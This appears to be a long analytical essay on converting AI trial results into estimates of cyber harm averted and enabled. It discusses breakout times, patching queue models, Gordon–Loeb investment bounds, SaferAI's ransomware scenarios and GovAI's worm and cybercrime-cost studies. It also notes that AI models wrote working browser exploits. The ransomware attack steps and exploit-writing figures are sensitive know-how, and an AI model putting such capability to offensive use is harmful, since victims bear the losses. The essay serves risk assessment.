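CrowdStrike says that the average breakout was 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes in 2024. With an average response of 60 minutes, the chance of containing an intruder before breakout would have fallen from 55% to 38%. Cutting the response time by 30% raises the chance only to 50%. To get back to 55%, the team would have to cut its response time by 40%, to 36 minutes. The 30% cut still averts harm, because without it the chance would be 38%.

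It is unclear how much of this acceleration comes from AI. CrowdStrike attributes it to AI, but Sophos's responders confirmed only one use of generative AI by an attacker in that year's cases, a fake video that the intended victim reported. The true number is probably higher, because the use of AI is often impossible to prove after the fact.

The table's last two rows are less reassuring than they look, because Sophos's figures come from attacks that defenders often did not stop in time. The time is counted from the intruder's entry, which defenders may not notice for days. The median intruder in Sophos's cases was inside for three days. Kutscher gives a median of 14 days for Mandiant's cases, and 122 days for espionage. If a team takes three days on average to notice and contain an intruder, saving 18 minutes raises its chance of beating a 79-hour attacker by less than 0.2 percentage points.

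Earlier detection could do much more. In Sophos's cases, data theft came only about 1.9 hours before the attack was detected. If that is a median, detecting attacks two hours sooner would have alerted defenders before the theft in about half of the cases where data was stolen, although they would still have needed time to act. An AI that finds the one important alert in a backlog could make detection that much earlier, but one that helps write up the ticket afterwards could not, even if both save the same number of minutes in a trial.

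### The race to patch software

Defenders can also spend saved time fixing flaws before attackers use them, and the value of speed varies as much here as it does in responding to intruders. CrowdStrike looked at flaws with published, working attack code and found that 88% of the exploitation it observed in the first half of 2026 came within 48 hours of the code's release. A company that patches in one day instead of five would avoid much of that. But Kutscher estimates that exploitation now begins, on average, seven days before a patch is available, and faster patching can't protect those early victims. By contrast, in 52 cases where Sophos confirmed which flaws attackers used, the median gap between the patch or warning and the attack was 322 days. These victims had plenty of time to act, so saved hours would have helped them only if spent on a patch they were neglecting.

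*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, April 2026) models this race as a backlog of unpatched flaws. Flaws join the backlog when someone creates or discovers them, and leave when defenders patch them or attackers exploit them. Defenders have a fixed patching capacity, while the rate of exploitation is proportional to the size of the backlog. The model represents AI by speeding up parts of the process fourfold.

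| Scenario | New flaws per unit of time | Patching capacity | Exploited per unit of time | Share of new flaws exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 2.5 | 2.06 | 41% |
| Everything four times as fast | 20 | 10 | 8.24 | 41% |
| Everything except patching four times as fast | 20 | 2.5 | 13.23 | 66% |

When everything in Yun and colleagues' model runs four times as fast, the backlog stays the same size but exploits per hour quadruple. They conclude that matching attackers' acceleration may not be enough to reduce exploitation. But this result follows directly from the set-up, because speeding everything up equally produces four times as many events of every kind per hour without changing the chance that attackers exploit any particular flaw. When everything except patching speeds up, that chance rises and the backlog nearly doubles.

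The exploit figures also seem too low. In the long run, every flaw that joins the backlog has to leave it. If five arrive and defenders can patch at most 2.5, attackers must exploit at least 2.5 rather than 2.06. Under the model's rules, the three scenarios should give about 2.5, 10 and 17.5 exploits. The pattern is the same, but this simpler arithmetic makes it easier to see which assumption matters.

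That assumption is the fourfold rise in new flaws. If only attackers became four times as fast, they would still exploit 2.5 flaws per unit of time. They would reach each flaw sooner and the backlog would shrink, but defenders would patch just as many as before. If attackers and defenders both became four times as fast while new flaws kept arriving at the old rate, patching capacity would be double what was needed. The backlog would almost vanish, and exploits would fall to about 0.1 per unit of time. So speeding up attackers and defenders equally could be very good or very bad for security, depending on how many more flaws AI creates or uncovers.

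The number of flaws found could rise, because AI helps people write far more code and is good at finding weaknesses in existing code. But existing code contains a limited number of flaws, so faster discovery cannot keep raising the number found forever unless new code keeps adding more.

The model also treats a flaw as gone once someone has exploited it, although the same flaw can let in many attackers until somebody patches it. If exploited flaws stayed open until patched, the backlog would grow without limit in all three scenarios, because flaws arrive faster than defenders can patch them. Yun and colleagues checked their general approach against 4,410 flaws in 260 open-source projects, and it closely reproduced the size of the backlog. The data records when people found and fixed each flaw but not when attackers used it, so it cannot test the exploit figures. In that data, a minority of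 flaws stay open for a very long time. A tool that speeds up the typical patch but not these slow ones could improve the average considerably while leaving much of the exposure in place.

An October follow-up drops the idea that one exploit ends the matter. In Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, each open flaw attracts a growing crowd of attackers, who exploit it and move on. Defenders first have to discover the flaw and then wait their turn for a patch. The expected number of exploits per flaw is finite only if:

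**attackers' growth rate < both the discovery rate and the effective patching rate**

The effective patching rate is patching capacity minus the rate at which new flaws arrive. In the example without AI, the rates are 0.15 for attackers' growth, 0.25 for discovery and 0.20 for effective patching, which gives an average of 34 exploits per flaw. Doubling the capabilities of both sides raises attackers' growth to 0.55, discovery to 0.50 and effective patching to 1.20. Discovery is now slower than attackers' growth, so the expected number of exploits becomes infinite.

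Every real flaw is exploited a finite number of times, but the model's average becomes infinite because a few flaws stay open for a very long time while the number of attackers targeting them grows exponentially. Real attacker numbers cannot grow that way forever. In a second version of the model, attackers gradually lose interest, and the average stays finite.

The threshold also depends on which rates double. Growth is the rate at which attackers attract others minus the rate at which they finish and leave. Cosandal and colleagues double the attraction rate from 0.4 to 0.8 but hold the leaving rate at 0.25, so growth nearly quadruples, from 0.15 to 0.55. If AI also let attackers finish twice as fast, growth would only double, to 0.30, and their formula would give about seven exploits per flaw, down from 34. If the rate of new flaws doubled as well, the average would return to 34 per flaw,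 but there would be twice as many flaws. This is again the same process running twice as fast.

Neither paper measures AI's effect on any of these rates, so neither can estimate the harm averted. The threshold is more useful for deciding where saved time should go. Extra patching capacity helps little if a team takes months to discover its flaws, as does better discovery if the team already has a long list of unpatched ones. Cosandal and colleagues show that, for a fixed total of the two capacities, expected exploits are lowest when the discovery rate equals the effective patching rate.

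### From security effort to losses

The calculations so far start with minutes and try to work forwards. An alternative is to ask how much an extra dollar or hour of security work has reduced losses in the past. Economists have a standard model for this, from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. An attack on an organisation's data succeeds with probability *v* if the organisation spends nothing more on security. Spending *z* dollars lowers that probability to S(z, v). The benefit, before subtracting the cost, is:

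**harm averted = (v − S(z, v)) × L**

Here *L* is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that someone attacks. The model assumes that each extra dollar spent on security reduces risk less than the one before. For two families of the function *S*, Gordon and Loeb proved that a company should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss on security. If *v* is 50% and *L* is $1 million, the expected loss is $500,000 and the limit is about $184,000.

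Companies still use this 37% limit as a rule of thumb, and the University of Maryland's business school, where the model comes from, recommended it again in September as a practical benchmark (Maryland Smith Research, 2026). But the limit does not always hold. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed a function that meets all of the model's conditions and justifies spending up to 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition brings the limit close to 100%. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later guide to the model, adds that mathematicians have since extended the 37% result to a much wider range of functions, though it still fails outside that range.

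When converting saved time into averted harm, the limit matters less than the function S, which nobody has measured for AI tools. Suppose AI frees 1,000 hours a year, worth $60,000, and the company spends all of them on security. One of Gordon and Loeb's families includes the case S = v ÷ (αz + 1), where α measures how productive the spending is. In this case, the 1,000 hours avert about $190,000 of expected loss if $100,000 of work would halve the chance of a breach, but only about $28,000 if halving it would take $1 million. Willemson points out that there is no reason to think either family of functions matches how security spending works in any real case.

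The assumption of steadily diminishing returns is doubtful too. If the defender always takes 60 minutes and the attacker always takes 30, time savings prevent no harm until they exceed 30 minutes, and then they prevent all of it. The model also holds the threat fixed, so it leaves out attackers who respond to better security by trying harder or choosing another victim.

The limited evidence comes mostly from comparing organisations. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2023) reviewed studies of which security measures work. Attack surface management (finding and reducing the systems that outsiders can reach) consistently ranked first, and prompt patching ranked second. This suggests that a team with spare hours might prevent more harm by closing off forgotten servers than by reviewing more alerts. However, the ranking doesn't give the harm averted per hour. Woods and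 Seymour also found that no authority collects evidence on which measures work, and that it is scattered across academic studies and industry papers.

Incident reports support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. Palo Alto Networks found that misconfigurations or gaps in security coverage materially helped the attacker in over 90% of its cases. If so, many victims were breached because of problems that faster alert handling would not have fixed. But the report covers only organisations that had an incident. If 90% of other organisations had similar gaps, the gaps would not explain who gets breached.

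Sophos's figures have the same weakness as IBM's. Intruders stayed for a median of two days at companies that paid Sophos to monitor their systems, compared with five days at companies that called it in to investigate. Constant monitoring probably helps, but the two groups of companies may differ in other ways, and Sophos sells the monitoring service.

Comparing organisations can even make good security look harmful. A bank has more to steal than a bakery, so it buys more protection and attracts more attacks. A researcher who compared spending with breaches might conclude that spending causes breaches. Woods and Böhme's *SoK* shows how simple correlations like this produce spurious results. Studies that try to correct for how attractive each company is as a target tend to find that security measures reduce incidents. The correction needs good data on what makes a target attractive, but companies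 rarely publish that or their losses. Insurers have more data, but their claims leave out uninsured losses. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs* describes policymakers as relying heavily on intuition and indirect measures, and argues that they should track harm itself.

More security work therefore probably prevents some losses, but there is no credible general figure for how much an extra hour prevents. An estimate of harm averted has to use a wide range for the loss prevented per hour, and should probably use separate ranges for hours spent on alerts, patching and reducing exposure.

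A randomised trial could avoid the problem of comparing unlike companies, but serious breaches are too rare for a small trial to detect a change in their frequency. If 5% of organisations have a serious breach each year and AI reduced that to 4%, researchers would need about 6,700 organisations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could run a much smaller trial by giving AI to randomly chosen security teams, staging realistic, unannounced attacks on every team's live systems, and measuring the time from the intruder's entry to containment. These times would already include the effects of staffing, queues and slow approvals, so converting the time saved into harm averted would require assumptions only about real attackers and their victims' losses.

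## Estimating the harm enabled by attacker success

An attacker trial measures how much AI helps people with a practice task. That help causes extra loss only if the attacker can also complete the other steps of a real attack. Even then, loss from an attack that would have succeeded without AI does not count as harm enabled by AI.

### From one step to a whole attack

Suppose an attack has five steps, and an attacker who reaches a step has a 50% chance of completing it. The whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). If AI raises the chance at one step to 75%, the attack succeeds 4.7% of the time. That gain of only 1.6 percentage points increases the number of successful attacks by half.

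That proportional rise is the same whether the other steps are easy or hard, as long as AI doesn't change them. An analyst with results for a single step should therefore apply the ratio (75 ÷ 50 = 1.5) to the whole attack's success rate, rather than adding the percentage-point increase. If AI helps at every step, the ratios multiply. Raising all five steps to 75% makes the attack succeed 24% of the time, more than seven times as often as before.

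If the attacker can't complete one of the other steps, doing better at this one gains them nothing. A criminal who gets into twice as many companies still can't hold them to ransom if they all keep backups out of reach and restore their systems from them. The companies do have to pay for the clean-up, but a simple chain leaves out that cost because it counts only complete successes.

RAND's trial tested whole attack chains, so its completion rates already account for every step in the exercise, but not for steps the exercise left out, such as evading a security team or getting a victim to pay.

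### What the attacker would have done without AI

The control group in a trial may be a poor measure of how attackers would do without AI, because a criminal may have money and contacts that participants lack. Murray and colleagues describe ransomware gangs that get their malware from a larger criminal group in return for about 20% of each ransom. Such gangs can use free attack tools, or pay perhaps $10,000 to $50,000 for code that exploits a particular flaw.

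Suppose a gang without AI can complete a step by itself half the time, and can buy a solution in half of the remaining cases. Its baseline is then 75%. If it also succeeds 75% of the time with AI, AI adds no successful attacks, although the gang saves the purchase price and might spend it on more attempts. A trial in which nobody could buy anything would show a gain of 25 points, from 50% to 75%. The trial's control group better represents novices without money or contacts, but those novices are also the most likely to get stuck at some other step.

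The harm also depends on what would have happened to the victim without AI. If one gang uses AI to break into a poorly defended company, another gang might have broken in a month later anyway. In that case, AI mostly brings the loss forward rather than adding to it, unless the second gang attacks as well.

### SaferAI's ransomware example

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation, published one of the first attempts to extend this calculation to annual losses. Their nine scenarios range from amateurs redirecting invoice payments through phishing to a state spying unit stealing weapons designs. In each scenario, expected annual loss has four factors: attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage.

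Murray and colleagues' worked example concerns gangs of about ten people who break into companies with revenues of $10 million to $50 million. The gangs get in through unpatched software, steal data, encrypt the company's systems and demand a ransom. The table gives the chance of completing each step without AI, and the most likely value with the best AI of October 2025, as estimated by a language model simulating experts. The researchers didn't ask for new estimates where the chance without AI was already 85% or more.

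| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Break in | 60% | 66% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 61% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 76% |
| Explore the network | 85% | Not re-estimated |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 70% |
| Collect data | 90% | Not re-estimated |
| Keep remote control | 90% | Not re-estimated |
| Send the data out | 85% | Not re-estimated |
| Encrypt systems | 80% | 82% |
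| Whole attack | 6.4% | About 10% |

No step's success rate rises by more than 11 percentage points, but the whole attack succeeds about 1.6 times as often. The 10% figure comes from multiplying the most likely values, so it illustrates how small gains compound and is not a result of the model.

Murray and colleagues estimate that, without AI, ten such gangs would each make 200 attempts per year, with a 6.4% chance of success per attempt and about $0.8 million of damage per success. The expected annual loss is $102 million.

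The estimate of ten gangs comes from several guesses. Murray and colleagues start with about 700 criminal groups and individuals who use rented ransomware, and assume that 200 of them are gangs of the right size. They then assume that 40% of these gangs attack companies of the relevant size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through software flaws. That leaves about nine gangs, which they round to ten, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

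The model uses 200 attempts a year, a figure chosen after three calculations gave 150, 350 and 400. The figure of 350 rests on evidence that each gang member carries out three or four successful attacks a year, or about 35 for a gang of ten. But 200 attempts with a 6.4% chance of success give only 13 successes, so if the evidence is right, the model includes little more than a third of the real ones. Since public records cover successful attacks much better than failed ones, it may be safer to estimate successes per gang directly and multiply them by AI's proportional effect.

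### How AI enters the models

Murray and colleagues link AI to the four factors through Cybench, a collection of capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench, the benchmark of real software flaws. They asked experts, for example, how likely a gang would be to complete a certain step if it had an AI that could solve every benchmark task up to a given difficulty.

Nine cybersecurity experts each estimated ten factors for the ransomware scenario above, at five levels of AI capability. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their reasons and gave a second round of estimates.

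This took too much of the experts' time to repeat for the other eight scenarios, so for those Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst. One human expert checked the model's answers for implausible values.

A *Monte Carlo simulation* combined the experts' estimates. It picks one expert, draws a random value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values to get an annual loss. Repeating this many thousands of times produces a range of possible losses. Using the same expert for every factor in a draw preserves any tendency of that expert to guess consistently high or low.

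Some of the links between benchmark scores and crimes are weak. Murray and colleagues use Cybench scores to estimate the chance that a victim pays a ransom, partly because Cybench includes cryptography puzzles, but they acknowledge that neither of their benchmarks suits ransom negotiations. Several experts also doubted that an AI's coding skill indicates how well it can negotiate.

### What the nine models found

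Estimated annual losses were higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest proportional increase was for amateur phishing. But Murray and colleagues included only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so we can't infer from this result how much of cybercrime AI makes worse.

The two exceptions were ransomware against large companies and state espionage. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Part of the fall, however, comes from how the models calculate averages. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the average is:

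**average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6**

If the values without AI are 1, 10 and 40, the average is 13.5. Suppose a simulated expert thinks AI changes nothing and keeps the most likely value at 10, but gives a narrower range of 5 to 15. The average drops to 10, and the estimated loss falls by about a quarter. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often gave ranges that were too narrow in this way.

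The most important of the four factors varied by scenario, so a trial's completion rate covers a different share of the harm in each type of attack. The number of attempts was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts thought more attempts would expose attackers to the police and require more infrastructure.

The human experts disagreed most about quantities, such as how many new gangs AI would create. Some thought the main barrier to this kind of crime is getting accepted by a ransomware supplier, not technical skill. LockBit, once the largest supplier, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could use old, freely available ransomware code, although a gang without a reputation may struggle to make victims believe its threats.

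Human and simulated experts gave similar chances of success for the ransomware scenario, differing by 6% on average. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied. If two factors are each 70% lower, their product is 91% lower, an elevenfold difference. In some cases, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total loss were more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth, but if the human experts are, the other eight models probably understate the harm.

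Even the simulated experts' estimates produce a very wide range of losses. For this one scenario with October 2025 AI, the middle 90% of simulated annual losses run from about $9 million to $1.7 billion.

Murray and colleagues offer their exact numbers as a starting point for criticism and advise against using them for decisions. They leave out defenders' use of AI, which is right for estimating harm enabled but means that their totals are not estimates of net risk. Their models also leave out ordinary reactions that would reduce harm enabled, such as companies patching faster after a wave of attacks. The models assume that every attacker in a scenario makes full use of AI without safeguards, so the results need scaling down if only some do.

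### Worms and the one step that stops most attackers

In the ransomware example, AI helps a little with several steps that gangs can already complete. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit, study an attack in which a single step stops almost all attackers.

A worm is malicious software that spreads from one computer to another by itself. In 2017, two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, encrypted or destroyed data on computers around the world. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. Worse versions could plausibly have caused about $100 billion, because WannaCry contained an accidental off switch that stopped it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers mainly targeted Ukraine.

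The hard step is writing an "elite exploit", which is code that takes over a computer remotely without the user doing anything, gains at least administrator rights, and works on more than ten million systems. The makers of WannaCry and NotPetya didn't have to write one, because in April 2017, before both attacks, hackers leaked exploits developed by the US National Security Agency. People able to write such code seem rarer than people willing to release it. Between 1998 and 2005, when security was weaker, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to millions of computers.

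Halstead and Righetti divide attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, they multiply the chance that its members are able to launch such a worm by the chance that at least one is willing. This gives the yearly chance of an attack from that class, p, and then:

**chance of at least one attack = 1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × … × (1 − p5)**

This example uses invented numbers for two classes of attacker. States are able to attack, and there is a 3% chance each year that at least one is willing. Professional hackers working alone have a 1% chance of being able and a 50% chance that at least one is willing. Together, these give a 3.5% yearly chance of an attack. If AI raises the hackers' chance of being able from 1% to 20%, that rises to 12.7%. If each attack causes $10 billion of damage, the harm enabled is about $920 million a year.

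Halstead and Righetti then asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) to suppose a study had found that AI enables 25% of moderately skilled lone hackers to write an elite exploit within three months of full-time work. By default, respondents were to assume that anyone could download the AI and run it without safeguards.

Given that result, the median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The median expected damage from all such worms that year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. In the five-class model, which covers only the first major attack, the increase is roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

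This is the closest anyone has come to converting a trial result into a loss, because it starts from an uplift figure that a trial could in principle measure, though nobody has run that trial. RAND gave participants eight hours rather than three months, and none of its tasks required a new exploit this powerful.

The survey was also small, with eight experts and 13 superforecasters in the first round in mid-2025 and only four experts in the second that winter. The respondents' estimates of damage without better AI look high. If expected damage rose at most fivefold and reached tens of billions of dollars a year, it must have started at a few billion or more. WannaCry and NotPetya together cost about $11 billion, or roughly $1 billion a year over the decade since. The respondents may still be right, because a 4% yearly chance of a $100 billion worm would add $4 billion to expected annual damage,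 but the historical record can't confirm a chance that small.

The harm added by tripling the probability of an attack also depends on the starting probability. A rise from 1% to 3% in the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack adds $200 million to expected yearly losses, while a rise from 5% to 15% adds $1 billion.

All of these figures assume the imagined result. The median expert expected AI to reach that level in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, but both forecasts now look too late. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write working attacks for a set of flaws in Firefox, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, succeeded 181 times on the same flaws. Halstead and Righetti think a freely available model as capable as Mythos Preview, without safeguards, might meet their condition. An analyst who gives this a 30% chance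 next year, and thinks it would add $5 billion of expected damage if it happened, should count $1.5 billion.

### Yearly cybercrime losses as a baseline

An analyst can start from the total cost of cybercrime and estimate the proportion by which AI raises it, instead of building up losses from scenarios. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* puts the total at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Earlier estimates ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions.

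Individuals lose about $200 billion of this, and businesses lose or spend another $200 billion responding to attacks. GovAI scaled up the figure for individuals from an American survey of victims and the figure for businesses from a British one. The remaining $100 billion is spending on defence. A calculation based on successful attacks should exclude it, because companies pay for defence whether or not anyone breaks in.

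The uplift from a hacking trial also applies only to the part of the other $400 billion in losses caused by attacks like those in the trial. The total includes internet-enabled fraud, and a criminal who talks a pensioner into making a bank transfer doesn't need to break into a network. Suppose these attacks cause $40 billion of the losses, and AI makes them succeed 1.5 times as often. The harm enabled is then $20 billion. Applying the same ratio to all $400 billion would give $200 billion, which is ten times too high.

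The scenarios have the opposite problem, because each covers so little cybercrime. SaferAI's ransomware example, at $102 million a year, is about 0.02% of GovAI's total. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the change in all cybercrime would take many more models.

Some AI companies' safety frameworks call for extra safeguards at around $100 billion of damage. GovAI points out that a 20% rise in cybercrime would reach that level, and that criminals could cause such a rise just by using existing methods more efficiently. But it also finds that loss data are too incomplete to directly detect gradual increases due to AI. Criminals could therefore already be using AI to cause tens of billions of dollars of extra damage without the increase being visible in the totals.

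### Epidemics

Biological attacks have no yearly loss to scale up. Murray and colleagues note in their paper on methods that the lack of attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on the risk. That limit is loose, because fifty years without a deliberate epidemic would still be compatible with a yearly chance of almost 6%.

Murray and colleagues also describe work by Righetti that, like the worm study, starts from a hypothetical trial result. In one case, the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza is 10 percentage points higher with AI. Righetti then estimates how much more likely this would make an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues used different tasks, but it can't exclude a gain of about that size, because the 95% interval for the gain in completing all three core tasks reached almost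 11 percentage points.

The harm also depends on how many people attempt an attack and how often those who make the virus start an epidemic. As an invented example, suppose a million people have the relevant education and each has a one in ten million chance per year of trying to cause an epidemic, which works out to one attempt every ten years. If AI raises the share of those who try who could make the virus from 5% to 15%, and one in ten of those who make it start an epidemic, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises by 0.1 percentage points.

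If one in a million would try instead, the rise is ten times as large. A trial can measure the change from 5% to 15%, but not how many people would want to do this or whether a virus made this way would spread. AI might also increase the number who try, if people who had assumed they would fail come to think they could succeed.

### Multiplying factors or asking experts directly

Many of these inputs are guesses, and their errors multiply. If each of four inputs could be wrong by a factor of three, and the errors are independent, the product is typically uncertain by a factor of about nine. If all four are off by that much in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 81. It may therefore be better to describe an AI to experts and ask how much extra damage they expect.

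Multiplication can also leave out the effects that matter most. When a type of attack becomes more profitable, more criminals take it up. When losses grow, companies spend more on security and governments may step in. An expert who estimates total damage directly can account for these effects, but a model with four separate factors can't unless someone adds the connections between them. Agreement on the individual factors may also be misleading. If experts agree on every factor but not on the total, they must disagree about how the factors combine, and a model that combines them in one fixed way hides that disagreement.

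The main reply is that a single figure hides even more. Two experts who give different totals may disagree about AI or may have different attacks in mind, and narrower questions make it easier to tell which. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, such questions revealed a disagreement about whether skill or criminal connections limit the number of gangs. In the worm study, they showed that respondents disagreed mostly about how willing states are to attack and how capable mid-level attackers are. More research could reduce some of these disagreements, and someone who rejects one assumption can change it and recalculate.

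Halstead and Righetti cite evidence that breaking a question into parts makes estimates more accurate in some cases, but also that simple models generally forecast at least as well as complex ones, especially when data are sparse. The second finding favours a model like theirs, with three parameters per class of attacker, over one with nine steps and several more guesses used to estimate the number of gangs.

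Halstead and Righetti also used both methods, and found that the model and the direct estimates agreed on the order of magnitude. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because largely the same people supplied both sets of estimates after reading the same 16-page briefing, and Halstead and Righetti chose the model's damage figures themselves.

I would build the estimate from the factors, then check it by asking different experts to estimate the harm directly. If the two estimates differ tenfold, the experts can at least debate specific factors.

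## Scaling up by the number of defenders and attackers, and by who uses AI

Trials measure AI's effect on a few hundred people, so estimating net risk means scaling their results up to a whole population. On the defenders' side, multiplying the time saved per person by the number of defenders badly overstates the harm averted. ISC2's *Employers Must Act Cybersecurity Workforce Growth Stalls as Skills Gaps Widen* (2024), from a professional association for security staff, puts the world's security workforce at 5.5 million. If each saved five hours a week for 48 weeks, they would save 1.3 billion hours a year. In the more favourable Gordon and Loeb example above, each hour averts about $190 of expected loss. At that rate AI would avert $250 billion a year, or more than 60% of the $400 billion that GovAI estimates cybercrime costs its victims.

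Few of those 5.5 million people do the work that the trials tested. In ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), 5% of respondents were security analysts. The rest included managers, engineers, consultants and auditors. If the whole workforce has the same mix, about 275,000 people are analysts. The $190 is an average over the first 1,000 hours at one company, and each further hour there would avert less.

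Even the number of defenders is uncertain. Arab News' *Global cybersecurity workforce faces 2.8m shortfall, says BCG official* (2024) reports a Boston Consulting Group director's figure of 7.1 million. But a better count wouldn't fix the calculation, because the value of a defender's hour to everyone else depends on how defenders' efforts combine.

### How defenders' efforts combine

*System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Hal Varian, uses a city's walls to distinguish three cases. If the city relies on the strength of one wall that everyone builds together, its safety depends on *total effort*. If attackers climb over the lowest point, safety depends on the *weakest link*. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, safety depends on the *best shot*.

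Suppose three defenders put in 2, 4 and 10 units of effort, and AI raises one defender's effort by half.

| Whom AI helps | Efforts | Total effort | Weakest link | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2, 4, 10 | 16 | 2 | 10 |
| The weakest defender | 3, 4, 10 | 17 | 3 | 10 |
| The strongest defender | 2, 4, 15 | 21 | 2 | 15 |

Helping the strongest defender does the most for total effort and best shot, but nothing for the weakest link.

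Sorting alerts mostly protects the organisation that does it, so an analyst can estimate the benefit for each organisation and add up the results. A connected network is closer to the weakest-link case. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes how the credit agency Equifax patched a serious flaw within days of its announcement in March 2017 but missed one old web application. Attackers got in through that application in May and took records on about 148 million Americans, and patching every other server faster would not have stopped them.

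Large networks are more exposed to this problem. If each system has a 2% chance of being out of date, a company with 50 systems has a 64% chance of having at least one out of date, and a company with 200 has a 98% chance. Varian similarly concludes that adding people raises reliability in the total-effort case but lowers it in the weakest-link case, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds effort very burdensome.

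A software fix is close to a best shot, since one developer can write it for millions of users, but users have to install it. Microsoft patched the flaw behind WannaCry two months before the attack, which still hit hundreds of thousands of computers. An hour saved by a Microsoft developer could therefore prevent far more harm than an hour saved by an analyst at a small company, or almost none if customers don't update.

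People may also do less when others do more. In Varian's total-effort model, the defender with the highest benefit-cost ratio does all the work, and everyone else relies on them. If AI lowers another defender's security costs, but not enough to give that defender the highest ratio, total effort doesn't change.

### Weighting adoption by losses

Where each organisation mainly protects itself, the right way to scale up is by *exposure-weighted adoption*, the share of expected losses, not of organisations, that falls on defenders who use AI:

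**fall in total losses = fall among adopters × adopters' share of losses**

Suppose organisations that adopt AI make up 40% of all organisations but suffer only 10% of losses, perhaps because they were already well defended. If AI cuts successful attacks on them by 20% and the average loss per successful attack stays the same, total losses fall by 2% (20% × 10%). Multiplying by their 40% share of organisations instead would give 8%, four times the correct figure.

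The error can also go the other way. In NetDiligence's insurance data, the largest companies made few of the claims but accounted for over half the costs. If only those companies used AI, the same 20% cut would reduce total costs by more than 10%.

Individuals bear about half of the $400 billion that GovAI estimates cybercrime as a whole costs, and most of them have no security team that could use AI. So even if every business used AI, exposure-weighted adoption would be only about 50%, although better security at banks and email providers also protects their customers.

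The adopters' share of losses also has to account for attackers' use of AI. If adopters suffer $10 million of $100 million in losses, and attackers' AI adds $50 million that falls entirely on non-adopters, the adopters' share drops from 10% to 6.7%. The same tool then cuts total losses by 1.3% instead of 2%.

### Attacks that move to other victims

Criminals who fail against a well-defended company may try another one. Suppose adopters face 1,000 attempts a year, of which 10% succeed without AI and 8% succeed with it. AI would then cut successful attacks from 100 to 80. But if attackers redirect 200 of the attempts to non-adopters, where 15% succeed, there will be 64 successful attacks on adopters and 30 on non-adopters. The total is 94, so AI prevents six successful attacks instead of 20. In the example above, total losses would fall by 0.6% instead of 2%.

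If attackers redirect 500 attempts, there will be 115 successes in total, more than before anyone had AI. Giving AI to only some defenders stops reducing the total once attackers redirect about 286 attempts. The adopters are safer either way, but their gain doesn't measure the harm averted across all defenders.

The attacker trials can't measure what share of attempts would move to other targets, because the organisers chose the targets. Some kinds of attack probably move more than others. A gang looking for any company that will pay a ransom has many alternatives, while a spy who wants one firm's designs has few. If attackers can't tell which companies use AI, they can't avoid those companies and may become less willing to attack anyone.

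### How many defenders use AI

Surveys give very different adoption rates. For its 2025 study, ISC2 surveyed 16,029 people in July and August. Of these, 28% said they had integrated AI tools into their security work, 19% were testing them, and 22% were in early evaluation. ISC2 adds these up to 69% "on a path toward regular AI security tool use", but a tool under evaluation prevents few losses.

A year later, IBM found that one in four organisations had no AI or automation in their security operations, which implies that three in four had some. Tarre (2026), in *AI adoption rises as cybersecurity staff feel squeezed*, reports 83% from another survey, but that figure includes organisations that only plan to adopt AI.

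Adoption probably grew between the surveys. SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026) reports that 28.5% of security job adverts in the G7 countries listed AI skills, up from 14.2% a year earlier. But much of the gap between 28% and 75% may come from what the surveys count. IBM includes ordinary automation and surveyed only organisations that had suffered a breach. ISC2 surveyed individuals, 21% of whom worked at organisations with at least 20,000 employees and only about 15% at organisations with fewer than 100. Neither survey represents all organisations or weights them by losses.

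The choice of adoption rate matters a lot. If AI cuts adopters' losses by 20% and they suffer a proportional share of business losses, total business losses fall by 5.6% at 28% adoption and by 15% at 75%. Total cybercrime losses, including those of individuals, fall by about 3% to 7.5%.

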